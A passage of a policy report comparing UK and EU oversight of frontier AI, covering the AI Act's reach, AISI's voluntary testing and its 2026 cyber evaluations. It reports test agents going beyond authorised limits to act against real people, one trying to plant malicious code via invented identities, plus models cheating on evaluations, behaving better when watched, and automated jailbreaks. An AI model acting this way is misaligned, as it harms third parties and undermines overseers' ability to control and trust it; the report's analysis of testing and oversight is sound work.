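| Power to stop a release | No approval needed beforehand; the Commission can seek a restriction, withdrawal or recall in serious cases | No authority can block or recall a model because of its cyber abilities | Not at all |
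| Penalties | Up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | No fine for failing to assess, test or secure a frontier model | Not at all |

Voluntary practice can still involve serious work. At the AI summit that Britain and South Korea co-hosted in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. A company that breaks these promises risks embarrassment but not a fine. Meta was among the 16, although it later refused to sign the EU Code.

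The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to a model before its release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the company and the government disagree about whether a model is safe. The last gap seems the most serious. A developer with a good reputation has reason to let AISI test its model, because it gets free expert advice. It has much less reason to delay a profitable product when officials interpret the results more pessimistically than its own staff do.

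British law imposes some heavier penalties than the AI Act, but for other failings, such as not protecting personal data. If ministers extend the Online Safety Act to AI services, companies that break it could be fined up to 10 per cent of global revenue, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*.

The "not at all" entries may change. On 19 October the government tabled an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argued that it would let ministers inspect AI companies and require them to test their models. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment's practical effect depends on forthcoming secondary legislation and an industry consultation that has yet to take place.

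### A worked case: releasing a model that is good at hacking

Suppose an American developer is training a model that can find unknown flaws in common software and write exploits for them. The developer has signed the EU Code and plans to sell access to the model in the EU and Britain.

Once a developer knows during training that its model will pass 10^25 operations, it has two weeks to notify the European Commission, but it does not have to tell anyone in Britain. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) may hear about the model early if it has a good relationship with the developer, or learn of it from the press.

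Under the Code, the developer must assess a model before releasing it and hold it back if it judges the risk unacceptable. The AI Office may be unable to demand evidence at this stage, because the Act may not cover unreleased models. In Britain, AISI can ask for access but cannot require it, and the NCSC can help it interpret the results. If the developer agrees, British officials may know more about the model by then than officials in Brussels, who may receive no test results until the day of release.

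On the day a developer releases a frontier model, it needs no licence in the EU or the UK. It must give the EU's AI Office a report on the model's safety, but it doesn't have to submit anything to the British authorities.

If researchers find an easy way round the model's safeguards after release, the AI Office can demand documents, test the model itself and require the developer to fix the problem. If the danger is serious enough, the office can seek the model's withdrawal from the EU market. A developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

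British authorities would have few direct powers over the developer. AISI could test the released model and tell the company what it found, and the NCSC could warn potential victims. The PRA and FCA could tell banks to strengthen their defences, or restrict a bank's own use of the model. The Information Commissioner could investigate if the model leaked personal data, but a model's ability to hack does not in itself break data protection law. The Treasury could designate the developer as a critical third party if the financial system depended on its services. Regulators could then oversee the services it supplies to financial firms, but they would have no general power over the model.

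**After an attack.** Suppose a gang uses the model to shut down power companies in France and Britain. Once the developer reasonably suspects that its model contributed, the Code gives it two days to tell the AI Office. In Britain, current cyber security regulations require the power company to report the attack within 72 hours. The company can describe the damage, but it probably cannot tell which model the attackers used. The developer may be able to tell from its logs, but no British law requires it to volunteer them.

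The police could pursue the gang under the Computer Misuse Act. The Act also makes it an offence to supply a program believing that it is likely to be used for hacking. Prosecutors would struggle to prove that the developer believed this about a general-purpose model with safeguards and millions of law-abiding users.

If the developer publishes the model's weights, regulators would achieve little by acting after release, which is when the EU's powers are clearest. The rule that matters in that case is a duty to assess the danger before release, which EU law imposes and British law does not.

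### How far the EU's rules protect Britain

In practice the difference is smaller than it looks in the table. A developer usually trains one model and sells it around the world. If it tests that model for cyber offence to comply with the Code, it does not need to repeat the tests for Britain. Any safeguards it trains into the model also protect British users, unless it makes a separate version for Europe. Protecting the weights from theft benefits every country, since a thief could use them anywhere. Most of the leading American developers have signed at least the Code's safety chapter, so Britain gets much of the benefit of the EU's law without having to enforce it.

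Britain also has testing expertise that the EU would struggle to match. AISI recently found that two OpenAI tools could break its hardest hacking test in five hours, according to Constantin.

Britain has no right to the information that the EU's rules produce. Developers send their safety and incident reports to the European Commission, and British officials see them only if the developer or the Commission chooses to share them. EU decisions also do not bind companies in Britain, so a developer that had to withdraw a model from the EU market could still sell it to British customers. The AI Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU market, so the Commission has no mandate to protect Britain from a danger that mainly affects Britain.

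Smith argues that regulation is costly, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers had delayed or withheld 11 per cent of model releases in the EU, compared with 7 per cent in the UK. The figures also suggest that a few models go on sale in Britain before their developers have to meet the EU's requirements, or without their ever having to.

The EU and the UK responded differently to the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026. The EU's AI Office sent both companies formal requests for information. In Britain, Narayan announced no new duty for developers. He told Parliament that standard security measures would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. He also pointed to £115 million for two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and the other to build a government team that can respond when AI agents cause harm. Such a team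 could limit the damage from the next incident, but it would still depend on the developer to tell it what the model had done.

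## Where the EU AI Act applies to British firms

A British firm has to follow the EU AI Act, even without an office in the EU, if it sells an AI system or model there or if people there use what its system produces. In November 2026 the UK and the EU agreed to add the Act to the EU laws that apply in Northern Ireland, probably only for products such as medical devices. The Act does not apply to purely domestic business in the rest of the UK.

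### Who the Act covers

The Act gives different duties to different roles. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines an authorised representative as a person or company in the EU that a provider has appointed in writing to carry out its duties there. Providers outside the EU need a representative for high-risk systems and most general-purpose models, but deployers do not need one.

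Article 2 of the Act, reproduced in the ETO AGORA archive of AI laws, sets its territorial reach. The Act covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers foreign providers and deployers of AI systems if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". This stops companies from avoiding the Act by running a system abroad and sending the results back to the EU.

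It is unclear how far the output rule extends. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope, part 2* (2024) points out that a recital, part of the explanatory text at the front of the Act, refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, while Article 2 requires only that the output be used there. If a consultancy in Leeds uses AI to rank job applicants for a British retailer, and the retailer passes the ranking to its Dublin branch without telling the consultancy, the consultancy is covered by the wording of Article 2 but not by that of the recital. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law but not to contradict it, so a cautious firm would go by Article 2. It could also forbid its customers, by contract, to use the output in the EU.

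A firm within the Act's scope may still have no special duties, because the Act imposes none on most uses of AI. The Act also exempts AI systems supplied for military, defence or national security purposes, as Bird & Bird's *European Union Artificial Intelligence Act Guide* explains.

EU authorities might struggle to collect a fine from a British firm with no assets in the EU, because British courts do not generally enforce penalties imposed by foreign states. But the EU authorities can keep the firm's product off the EU market, which would be a greater loss than the fine for most exporters.

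### A London bank scoring customers in France

Suppose a London bank uses AI to score loan applications from people who live in France. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, but not of companies, and excludes fraud detection.

The bank could argue that it uses the score in London, where its staff decide on the loan. However, the score determines whether someone in France can borrow, and according to the recitals, the output rule exists partly to protect people in the EU. The bank would be unwise to rely on this argument, which no court has tested because the high-risk rules do not yet apply.

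In many cases a bank could not make the argument. British banks lost their automatic right to serve customers across the EU after Brexit, and several set up subsidiaries there. A subsidiary in Paris that uses the system is a deployer inside the EU, so the Act covers it even if the computers and the staff who run them are in London.

The bank's duties depend on who built the system. If it bought the system from a software company, that company is the provider and the bank is only a deployer. As a deployer, the bank must arrange human oversight and tell applicants that it is using AI. If the bank built the system itself, it is both provider and deployer, and it needs an authorised representative in the EU.

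The bank should therefore prepare to comply from 2 December 2027, when the postponed high-risk rules begin. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, so a bank that regularly rebuilds its scoring model would soon lose the exemption. EU data protection law already restricts fully automated lending decisions, and also applies to foreign firms that offer services to people in the EU.

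### A British company selling a fine-tuned model in Germany

Fine-tuning a model means training it further on a smaller set of examples to do a particular job better. If a company in Manchester downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on German legal documents and sells the result to law firms in Germany, it is clearly placing something on the EU market. Its obligations depend on whether the Act treats it as the provider of the underlying model or only of the product built on it.

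It becomes the model's provider only if its fine-tuning exceeds the limit in the Commission's guidelines, a third of the original training compute. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took about 9 × 10^24 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on 10 billion tokens, a large amount of legal text, would need:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^9) = 6 × 10^21 operations

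That is less than a thousandth of the original compute. The Manchester company would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to cross the threshold, which very few companies could afford. The original developer therefore remains responsible for the model.

An exception applies if the original developer has clearly barred others from distributing or using its model in the EU. A company that builds the model into a product and sells that product there anyway then counts as the model's provider, according to the same guidelines. The Manchester company should therefore read the model's licence before it starts.

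The company is still the provider of the finished product, which is an AI system. If the product is a chatbot, the company must already make clear to users they are dealing with a machine. If the company sold a version for choosing between job applicants, the high-risk rules would apply from December 2027 and the company would need an authorised representative. A German firm that imports a high-risk system has its own duties, but the law firm Freshfields notes that there are no importer or distributor roles for general-purpose models.

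The one-third rule spares small companies from writing safety reports on models they did not train, but it is based on the amount of further training a company does, not the effect of that training. Removing a model's safeguards or making it better at hacking can take very little compute. A British company could do either to an open-weight model and sell the result in Germany without taking on the duties of a model provider. The guidelines are not binding, so the Commission could change its approach if that happened.

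### A Belfast firm with customers only in the UK

Northern Ireland still follows many EU laws on goods, to avoid checks at the land border with Ireland. The Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit arrangement for Northern Ireland, lists most of these laws in Annex 2. When the EU passes a new law on goods, a joint committee of UK ministers and EU commissioners decides whether to add it to the list.

The European Commission proposed adding the AI Act to the Windsor Framework in March 2025. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2025/800* (2025), adopted the following month, set out the EU's position that the parts of the Act that lay down conditions for selling products belong in the Framework. In April 2025 a UK minister, Baroness Anderson of Stoke-on-Trent, replied in the UK Parliament's *Windsor Framework* (2025) that the government was assessing the proposal and that the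 Act's main provisions did not apply in Northern Ireland. The UK had still not decided on the proposal by 3 August 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026).

The joint committee adopted a decision on AI on 10 November 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Joint Statement on the Withdrawal Agreement Joint Committee, 10 November 2026* (2026). The decision, published as *Decision No 3/2026 of the Joint Committee* (Cabinet Office, 2026), adds a new EU law to Annex 2. The UK can normally agree to such an addition only if the Northern Ireland Assembly has approved it with support from both unionists and nationalists. This approval is not required in exceptional circumstances, or for laws that would not create a new regulatory border between Northern Ireland and Great Britain, according to the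 Windsor Framework Democratic Scrutiny Committee's *Inquiry into Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The joint statement gives no reason for the UK's agreement.

The EU's draft of the decision covered the Act only where it sets "conditions and technical specifications" for selling products, or for bringing them into use where this affects their free movement. The two sides may have changed the wording in the 19 months before they adopted it. If they kept it, the result for the Belfast firm depends on what it sells:

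- **An online service**, such as a tool that helps British employers sort job applications, probably stays outside the Act. The uncertainty is whether software sold on its own counts as a product.
- **A medical device containing AI** will probably have to meet the high-risk rules from August 2028 if the firm sells it in Northern Ireland, which already follows EU law on medical devices.
- **A machine containing AI** will face similar requirements from the same date, whatever the decision's wording. The Digital Omnibus moved these requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, which already applies in Northern Ireland.

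The machinery requirements will affect few firms at first because they cover only machines that use AI as a safety component and already fall under the EU's rules on outside assessment. The business department expects relatively few machines to meet both conditions at present. In August, the Assembly's scrutiny committee ran a public survey on the change and received no responses.

The draft's wording fits the duties of general-purpose model developers poorly, so the decision probably does not give the EU's AI Office power over frontier models in Northern Ireland. But a Belfast firm is more exposed to the output rule than most British firms. If a UK customer's staff in Dublin use the results of the firm's AI system, the Act may apply to the firm even though it has never sold anything in the EU.

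Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, called the proposed addition "more symbolic than strictly necessary", because any Northern Irish company selling AI products in the EU had to comply anyway (Irish Legal News, *AI businesses in Northern Ireland facing tougher regulation than rest of UK*). That is true of exporters, but the addition could create new duties for a manufacturer that sells only within the UK. Scannell also warned of a deepening "regulatory gulf" between Northern Ireland and the rest of the UK (Irish Legal News, *UK government refuses to be drawn on applying EU AI Act*).

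That gap could widen even if the joint committee makes no further decision, because Northern Ireland must follow later changes to any EU law on the list (Deb and McManus, 2026, *European Commission Work Programme 2027*). The main safeguard is the Stormont Brake, under which 30 Assembly members from at least two parties can ask the UK government to block a change, though the government makes the final decision. The November meeting did not settle whether to add the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, to the list.

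### The European Partnership Bill

The government announced the European Partnership Bill in the King's Speech of May 2026, as part of an effort to improve relations with the EU. The bill would give Parliament a say before EU laws apply in the UK under new agreements with the EU. According to *The UK-EU reset and the role of devolution* (Deb, 2026), those agreements concern carbon emissions trading, food and plant health, and energy. None of them concerns AI. The bill would also let ministers extend its provisions to future treaties with the EU, which could in principle include one on AI, but the UK and the EU would have to negotiate it first.

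Under the European Commission's draft agreement on food, *Agreement between the European Union and the United Kingdom*, the same rules would apply in the UK as in the EU "at all times", so the UK would have to change its rules whenever the EU did. The text becomes binding only after both sides sign it and complete their internal procedures. A similar treaty on AI would commit the UK to the AI Act's duties for model developers without giving it a vote on amendments. Ministers have rejected compulsory testing under British law and are unlikely to accept it through such a treaty.

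### What shared standards do

British and European rules on AI are closest in their technical standards. In January 2025 the UK government published a voluntary code of practice on the cyber security of AI. Its 13 principles cover AI systems from design to disposal and deal with dangers such as attackers tampering with training data. ETSI, a European standards body with British members, turned the code into a technical specification and then into a European standard, EN 304 223.

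Companies in Birmingham and Berlin can therefore secure their systems in the same way and show customers that they have done so. But the standard is voluntary, and following it does not prove that a company complies with the AI Act. That requires a "harmonised" standard, one that the Commission has requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission gave the job of writing the AI Act's standards mainly to two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Britain's national standards body belongs to both, so British experts can help write the standards even though the UK Parliament has not adopted the Act.

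### Alignment, recognition and voluntary compliance

Three arrangements can bring a British firm's practice into line with EU rules, and they differ in who can enforce them.

| Arrangement | What it means | Position for AI on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal alignment | UK law imposes the same rules as EU law | Northern Ireland only, probably just for products |
| Mutual recognition | Each side accepts the other's tests and certificates | None |
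| Voluntary compliance | A firm follows EU rules in its UK business, although UK law does not require it | Each firm decides |

The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade plans to update machinery law in Great Britain in line with the EU's Machinery Regulation. It is considering whether to include requirements on AI, but has not committed to copying the EU's.

Great Britain currently accepts machinery with the CE mark, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU rules, so a German manufacturer can sell the same machine in Britain without a second assessment. The EU does not accept the British equivalent, so a British manufacturer must meet EU requirements to sell in Germany. Mutual recognition for AI would also require Britain to have rules that the EU could recognise, and Britain has no general equivalent of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

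British firms may also follow the EU's AI rules voluntarily. In a letter of 17 August to the Assembly's scrutiny committee, the Cabinet Office (2026) predicted that machinery suppliers across the UK would "most likely" meet the EU's AI requirements as part of normal business, because most sell mainly to the EU. This is plausible for machinery, since building two versions of a machine is expensive. It is less plausible for software, because a company can switch a feature off for European customers, or keep a safeguard only for them, at little cost. A firm that complies voluntarily in Britain can also stop at any time without telling a regulator.

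## How the UK tests models under voluntary agreements with developers

Developers can also choose whether to let the UK government test their models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have agreed to work with AISI, which has tested some models with their developers' safety filters switched off. But the memoranda the government has published give AISI no enforceable right to test a model before release. In September 2026, after a request from the White House to American developers, AISI lost early access to new models for 17 days.

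### What the agreements promise

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that governments could test their next models before and after release, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*. By February 2024 AISI had begun testing unreleased models. The government later signed separate memoranda of understanding with three developers. A memorandum of understanding sets out how the parties intend to cooperate and normally creates no legal duty. All three include a clause stating that they are voluntary and not legally binding.

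DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is mostly about using AI in public services and supporting the British economy. In its only sentence on AISI, the two sides say they will continue joint research on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is vaguer. OpenAI agrees to work with the government to understand risks, and this work "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI. Neither text mentions access to a model before release.

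Google DeepMind went further in December 2025. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which runs for three years, the company promises AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". The memorandum does not define this phrase, which could mean early access to an unreleased model or only better access than other customers get to a released one. A separate research agreement covers joint publications and shared data, according to AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. One of the first research subjects under that agreement is how to monitor the reasoning that models write out before they answer.

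Microsoft followed in May 2026. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes joint research on how to evaluate dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* adds that the work will include tests of the company's frontier models, but does not say when.

The three memoranda do not specify how long AISI should have with a model, which version it should receive, or whether it should also see later versions. (The EU's Code of Practice suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations.) The developers do not promise to fix the problems AISI finds, or to delay a release until they have. Each memorandum allows for separate binding agreements, which could cover matters such as confidentiality.

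The same documents set out commercial ambitions. Google DeepMind and Google's cloud business will explore a version of the Gemini models for government departments, and OpenAI will help identify ways to use AI in the civil service and possibly in defence. All three memoranda state that they do not affect decisions on government contracts, but they still give ministers a reason to stay on good terms with the companies whose models AISI tests.

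### An evaluation from start to finish

A pre-deployment evaluation begins when a developer offers AISI a model. AISI doesn't need an offer to test open-weight models, because anyone can download them. It cannot test everything, and in its first year it concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones.

AISI and the developer then agree on the kind of access AISI will get. Frontier models usually come with filters, called classifiers, that block dangerous requests. If a classifier blocks a tester's request, the tester learns little about what the model could do without it. As a trusted partner, AISI can therefore have developers switch off their cyber classifiers, according to its *Incident Report*. It tests safeguards separately. In February 2026 it published an automated technique for producing "universal jailbreaks", inputs that get past a model's safeguards on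 many requests, and showed that the technique worked against the best-defended systems.

The developer determines how long AISI has for testing, because it sets the launch date and decides when a version is ready to share. That version may not be the final one. For an evaluation published in November 2025, AISI tested a pre-release "snapshot" of Anthropic's Opus 4.5, a copy of the model at one point in its development. Both sides have reason to keep details confidential at this stage, because an unreleased model is a valuable commercial secret and a detailed account of its weaknesses would help attackers.

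AISI's staff then give the model a set of tasks. The model usually works as an agent, which means it can use software tools and work through many steps without human help. Staff run each task several times because the same model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. They also read transcripts of what the agent did to check how it got its results. Much of this runs on Inspect, software that AISI wrote and gives away. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it too.

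AISI then tells the developer what it found, so that the developer can strengthen the safeguards before launch. AISI publishes only some of its evaluations, including those of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026, and the memoranda do not require it to publish any.

The developer alone decides whether to release the model, and could read an alarming report from AISI one day and launch the next.

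### What AISI's 2026 cyber tests found

AISI measures models' hacking ability in two ways. Its "narrow" tasks each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a weak code, and range from problems for a technically minded beginner to ones that need more than ten years' experience. Its "cyber ranges" are simulated computer networks in which an agent has to carry out every step of an attack. AISI found that the best models could complete only apprentice-level tasks in 2023 but began to complete expert-level ones in 2025.

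The ranges are harder because an agent has to plan and recover from mistakes over many hours. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the 32-step attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from beginning to end.

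AISI used both kinds of test to measure how far two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trail closed ones, and published the results in July 2026 as *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks. It also ran each model ten times on the simulated network and averaged the number of steps completed. For each open-weight model, it then looked for the closed model with the most similar results and compared their release dates.

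| Test | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Gap between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| 70 narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Simulated network attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | None; it did worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

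AISI based its estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on these results. The last row doesn't fit that estimate. Sonnet 4.5 came out seven months before DeepSeek V4-Pro and was not among the best closed models at hacking even then, so DeepSeek's model was more than seven months behind on this test. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer cyber ranges than narrow tasks. But criminals need to complete a whole attack, so the longer network tests may be the better guide to how useful a model is to them.

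Neither model had caught up with the April jump. If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would match it between August and November 2026, but AISI cautioned that its result does not predict this. Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model. They measured how far a model could get towards a working exploit, using 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, which averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

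The open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one full attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Opus attempt. But repeated attempts help only if some succeed, and DeepSeek's model stalled earlier than the others.

### The incident AISI reported in August 2026

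On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. Agents in a cyber test had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour, and published an account on 4 August.

The test compared two cyber ranges, using seven models over 122 runs. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions that AISI had not authorised. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a volunteer to accept it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

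Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs. That rate does not reliably indicate how often the model would do so elsewhere. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and the runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused what it had left online.

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, which means they did not escape from a sealed environment. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going outside the exercise. Nobody had told the agents what they were not allowed to do online. But AISI concluded that these conditions did not fully explain what happened, because some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.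 AISI could not tell whether, or when, the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

AISI also criticised its own decisions. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier, weaker models, and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It had no system for monitoring the agents as they worked. General network monitoring flagged the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began.

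OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents in their own testing in the preceding weeks. Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators wondered whether developers were using the disclosures to advertise how powerful their products were. AISI's incident makes that explanation less convincing, because AISI has no product to sell and the incident embarrassed it.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. With help from the NCSC, it tightened controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and revised how it designs tests. On 1 October it announced that it could resume "most evaluation activity" (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). It described the changes as a first phase, with more work to come.

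Some of the research can continue in simulations, without exposing real people. On 28 September AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulated tests more often than the company's earlier models. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on, as the agent in July tried to do.

### What a test can and cannot establish

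When a model completes a task, the tester knows the model can do at least that much. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls this a lower bound on the model's capabilities. Failure is weaker evidence of inability, because the model might have succeeded with better tools, better instructions or more attempts.

The number of attempts matters a great deal. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of completing a simulated attack each time it tries. The probability that it fails ten times in a row is:

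0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

So a ten-run test would more often than not record no successes at all. The probability that the same model succeeds at least once in a hundred attempts is:

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.99

At $85 an attempt, those hundred runs would cost $8,500, which a ransomware gang could easily afford. But in a real attack, repeated failures may alert the people defending the network. AISI's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success on a range does not prove that a model could break into a well-guarded bank.

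Tests that use little computing power can also underestimate a model. AISI limits how much text an agent can read and write in each attempt, and its research in 2026 found that raising the limit changes which tasks a model can solve. A developer in a hurry to launch leaves little time for longer runs.

A model can also pass a test without having the skill the test was meant to measure, by finding the answer through a loophole. In July AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Staff have to read the transcripts to detect it, which takes time. A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave better than it would in real use, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

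Test results also go out of date. AISI tests one version of a model with one set of tools, but developers update their models after launch and customers connect them to new software. The memoranda do not oblige a developer to submit an updated model for retesting. AISI also cannot test all the versions that other people make of open-weight models.

AISI warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a model. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models happened during this kind of internal work, so an outside test shortly before launch would have come too late to prevent them.

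### Cooperation and goodwill

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment evaluations, and that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. AISI is part of the state, so it can draw on national security expertise that private testers lack, which Microsoft gives as a reason for working with it.

Cooperation also gives AISI access that would be hard to specify in a law. Developers have switched off safety filters for AISI, which has also tested the systems that frontier companies use internally to monitor AI. A company that shared its models only because the law required it might provide the minimum. AISI seems to prefer persuasion. In October it said that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers and wanted to help the industry agree on good practice.

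The weakness of relying on developers' goodwill became clear in September 2026. Anthropic made its Mythos 5.1 model available only to a group of American organisations and did not give it to AISI. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*).

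The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the US president on cyber security. An American official said that the developers were "American companies" and that Washington wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. A British official confirmed the report, and Anthropic appeared to have complied (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

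Neither developer broke its memorandum with the UK, because neither had promised access before release. Even with early access, AISI could not have run its full set of tests before the new models came out on 22 September, because its highest-risk cyber evaluations were still on hold.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer count on early access. They want it to do more work that does not depend on access, such as helping to build a British industry of private AI testers. That would make AISI more resilient, but private testers would need the developers' permission too. The episode also suggests that access is least secure for the models that matter most, because a model that is better at hacking gives Britain more reason to test it early and the US government more reason to keep it within the US until American systems are ready.

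## How evaluation agreements between governments work

Britain also has agreements on AI testing with other governments, including the United States, Canada, Australia and Germany. National AI institutes use these agreements to share methods and findings, and occasionally to test a model together. Like AISI's published agreements with developers, they depend on goodwill. Despite the agreement with the United States, the White House asked American developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from AISI.

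### What a bilateral evaluation partnership is

In a bilateral evaluation partnership, two governments agree that the bodies that test AI models for them will work together. They usually record the agreement in a memorandum of understanding or a joint statement.

A treaty, by contrast, binds governments in international law, and British ministers normally have to lay it before Parliament before they ratify it. Ministers can agree a partnership much faster, but either side can abandon it just as quickly. Some partnerships support a treaty. In June 2026, for example, the British and German governments issued a statement on AI safety as part of a science partnership under their 2025 friendship treaty, but the statement sets no deadlines or penalties.

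AI institutes mostly exchange research methods and findings, much of which they also publish. Security agencies, by contrast, exchange secret material through intelligence-sharing arrangements. The best known is Five Eyes, whose members are the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. An agency that receives a secret report normally needs permission from the agency that produced it before passing it on.

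AISI can get access to an unreleased model through an agreement with its developer, but usually not through an agreement with a foreign government, because that government does not own the model either.

### The UK-US memorandum of April 2024

The first detailed partnership was with the United States. The British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed the memorandum, which took effect immediately, according to the US Commerce Department. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises what the two countries' institutes intended to do:

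- develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including methods and infrastructure
- carry out at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model
- work together on technical research
- explore exchanges of staff
- share information about all their activities, as far as national laws, regulations and contracts allow.

The joint test is the only item that specifies a number. It was a modest promise, because the institutes can test a publicly accessible model without special help from its developer. AISI's one-line description of the agreement also mentions plans to "share model access", but the government's summary does not.

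### Three joint tests

AISI lists three joint tests with its American counterpart, renamed CAISI in 2025, among its published work. The first two, in November and December 2024, were pre-deployment evaluations of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. Each institute ran its own tests of skills such as hacking, biology and software development, and they published the results together.

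Both institutes found that they could routinely get past the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards they tested. Their hacking tests of o1 gave different results. The American institute used 40 public challenges, of which o1 solved 45 per cent and the best of the other models it tested solved 35 per cent. The British institute used a different set, some of it private. At one level of difficulty, o1 solved 36 per cent of the tasks and the best comparison model solved 46 per cent. A government that had seen only one of these results could have misjudged whether o1 was better at hacking than the other models.

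The third test came 19 months later and covered Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) published the results on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and before its weights were due to be released for download. The institutes reused two tests described earlier: the 41 flaws in the Chrome browser and The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network.

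| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for progress towards a working exploit | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Chrome flaws on which the model could run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | Not stated | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |

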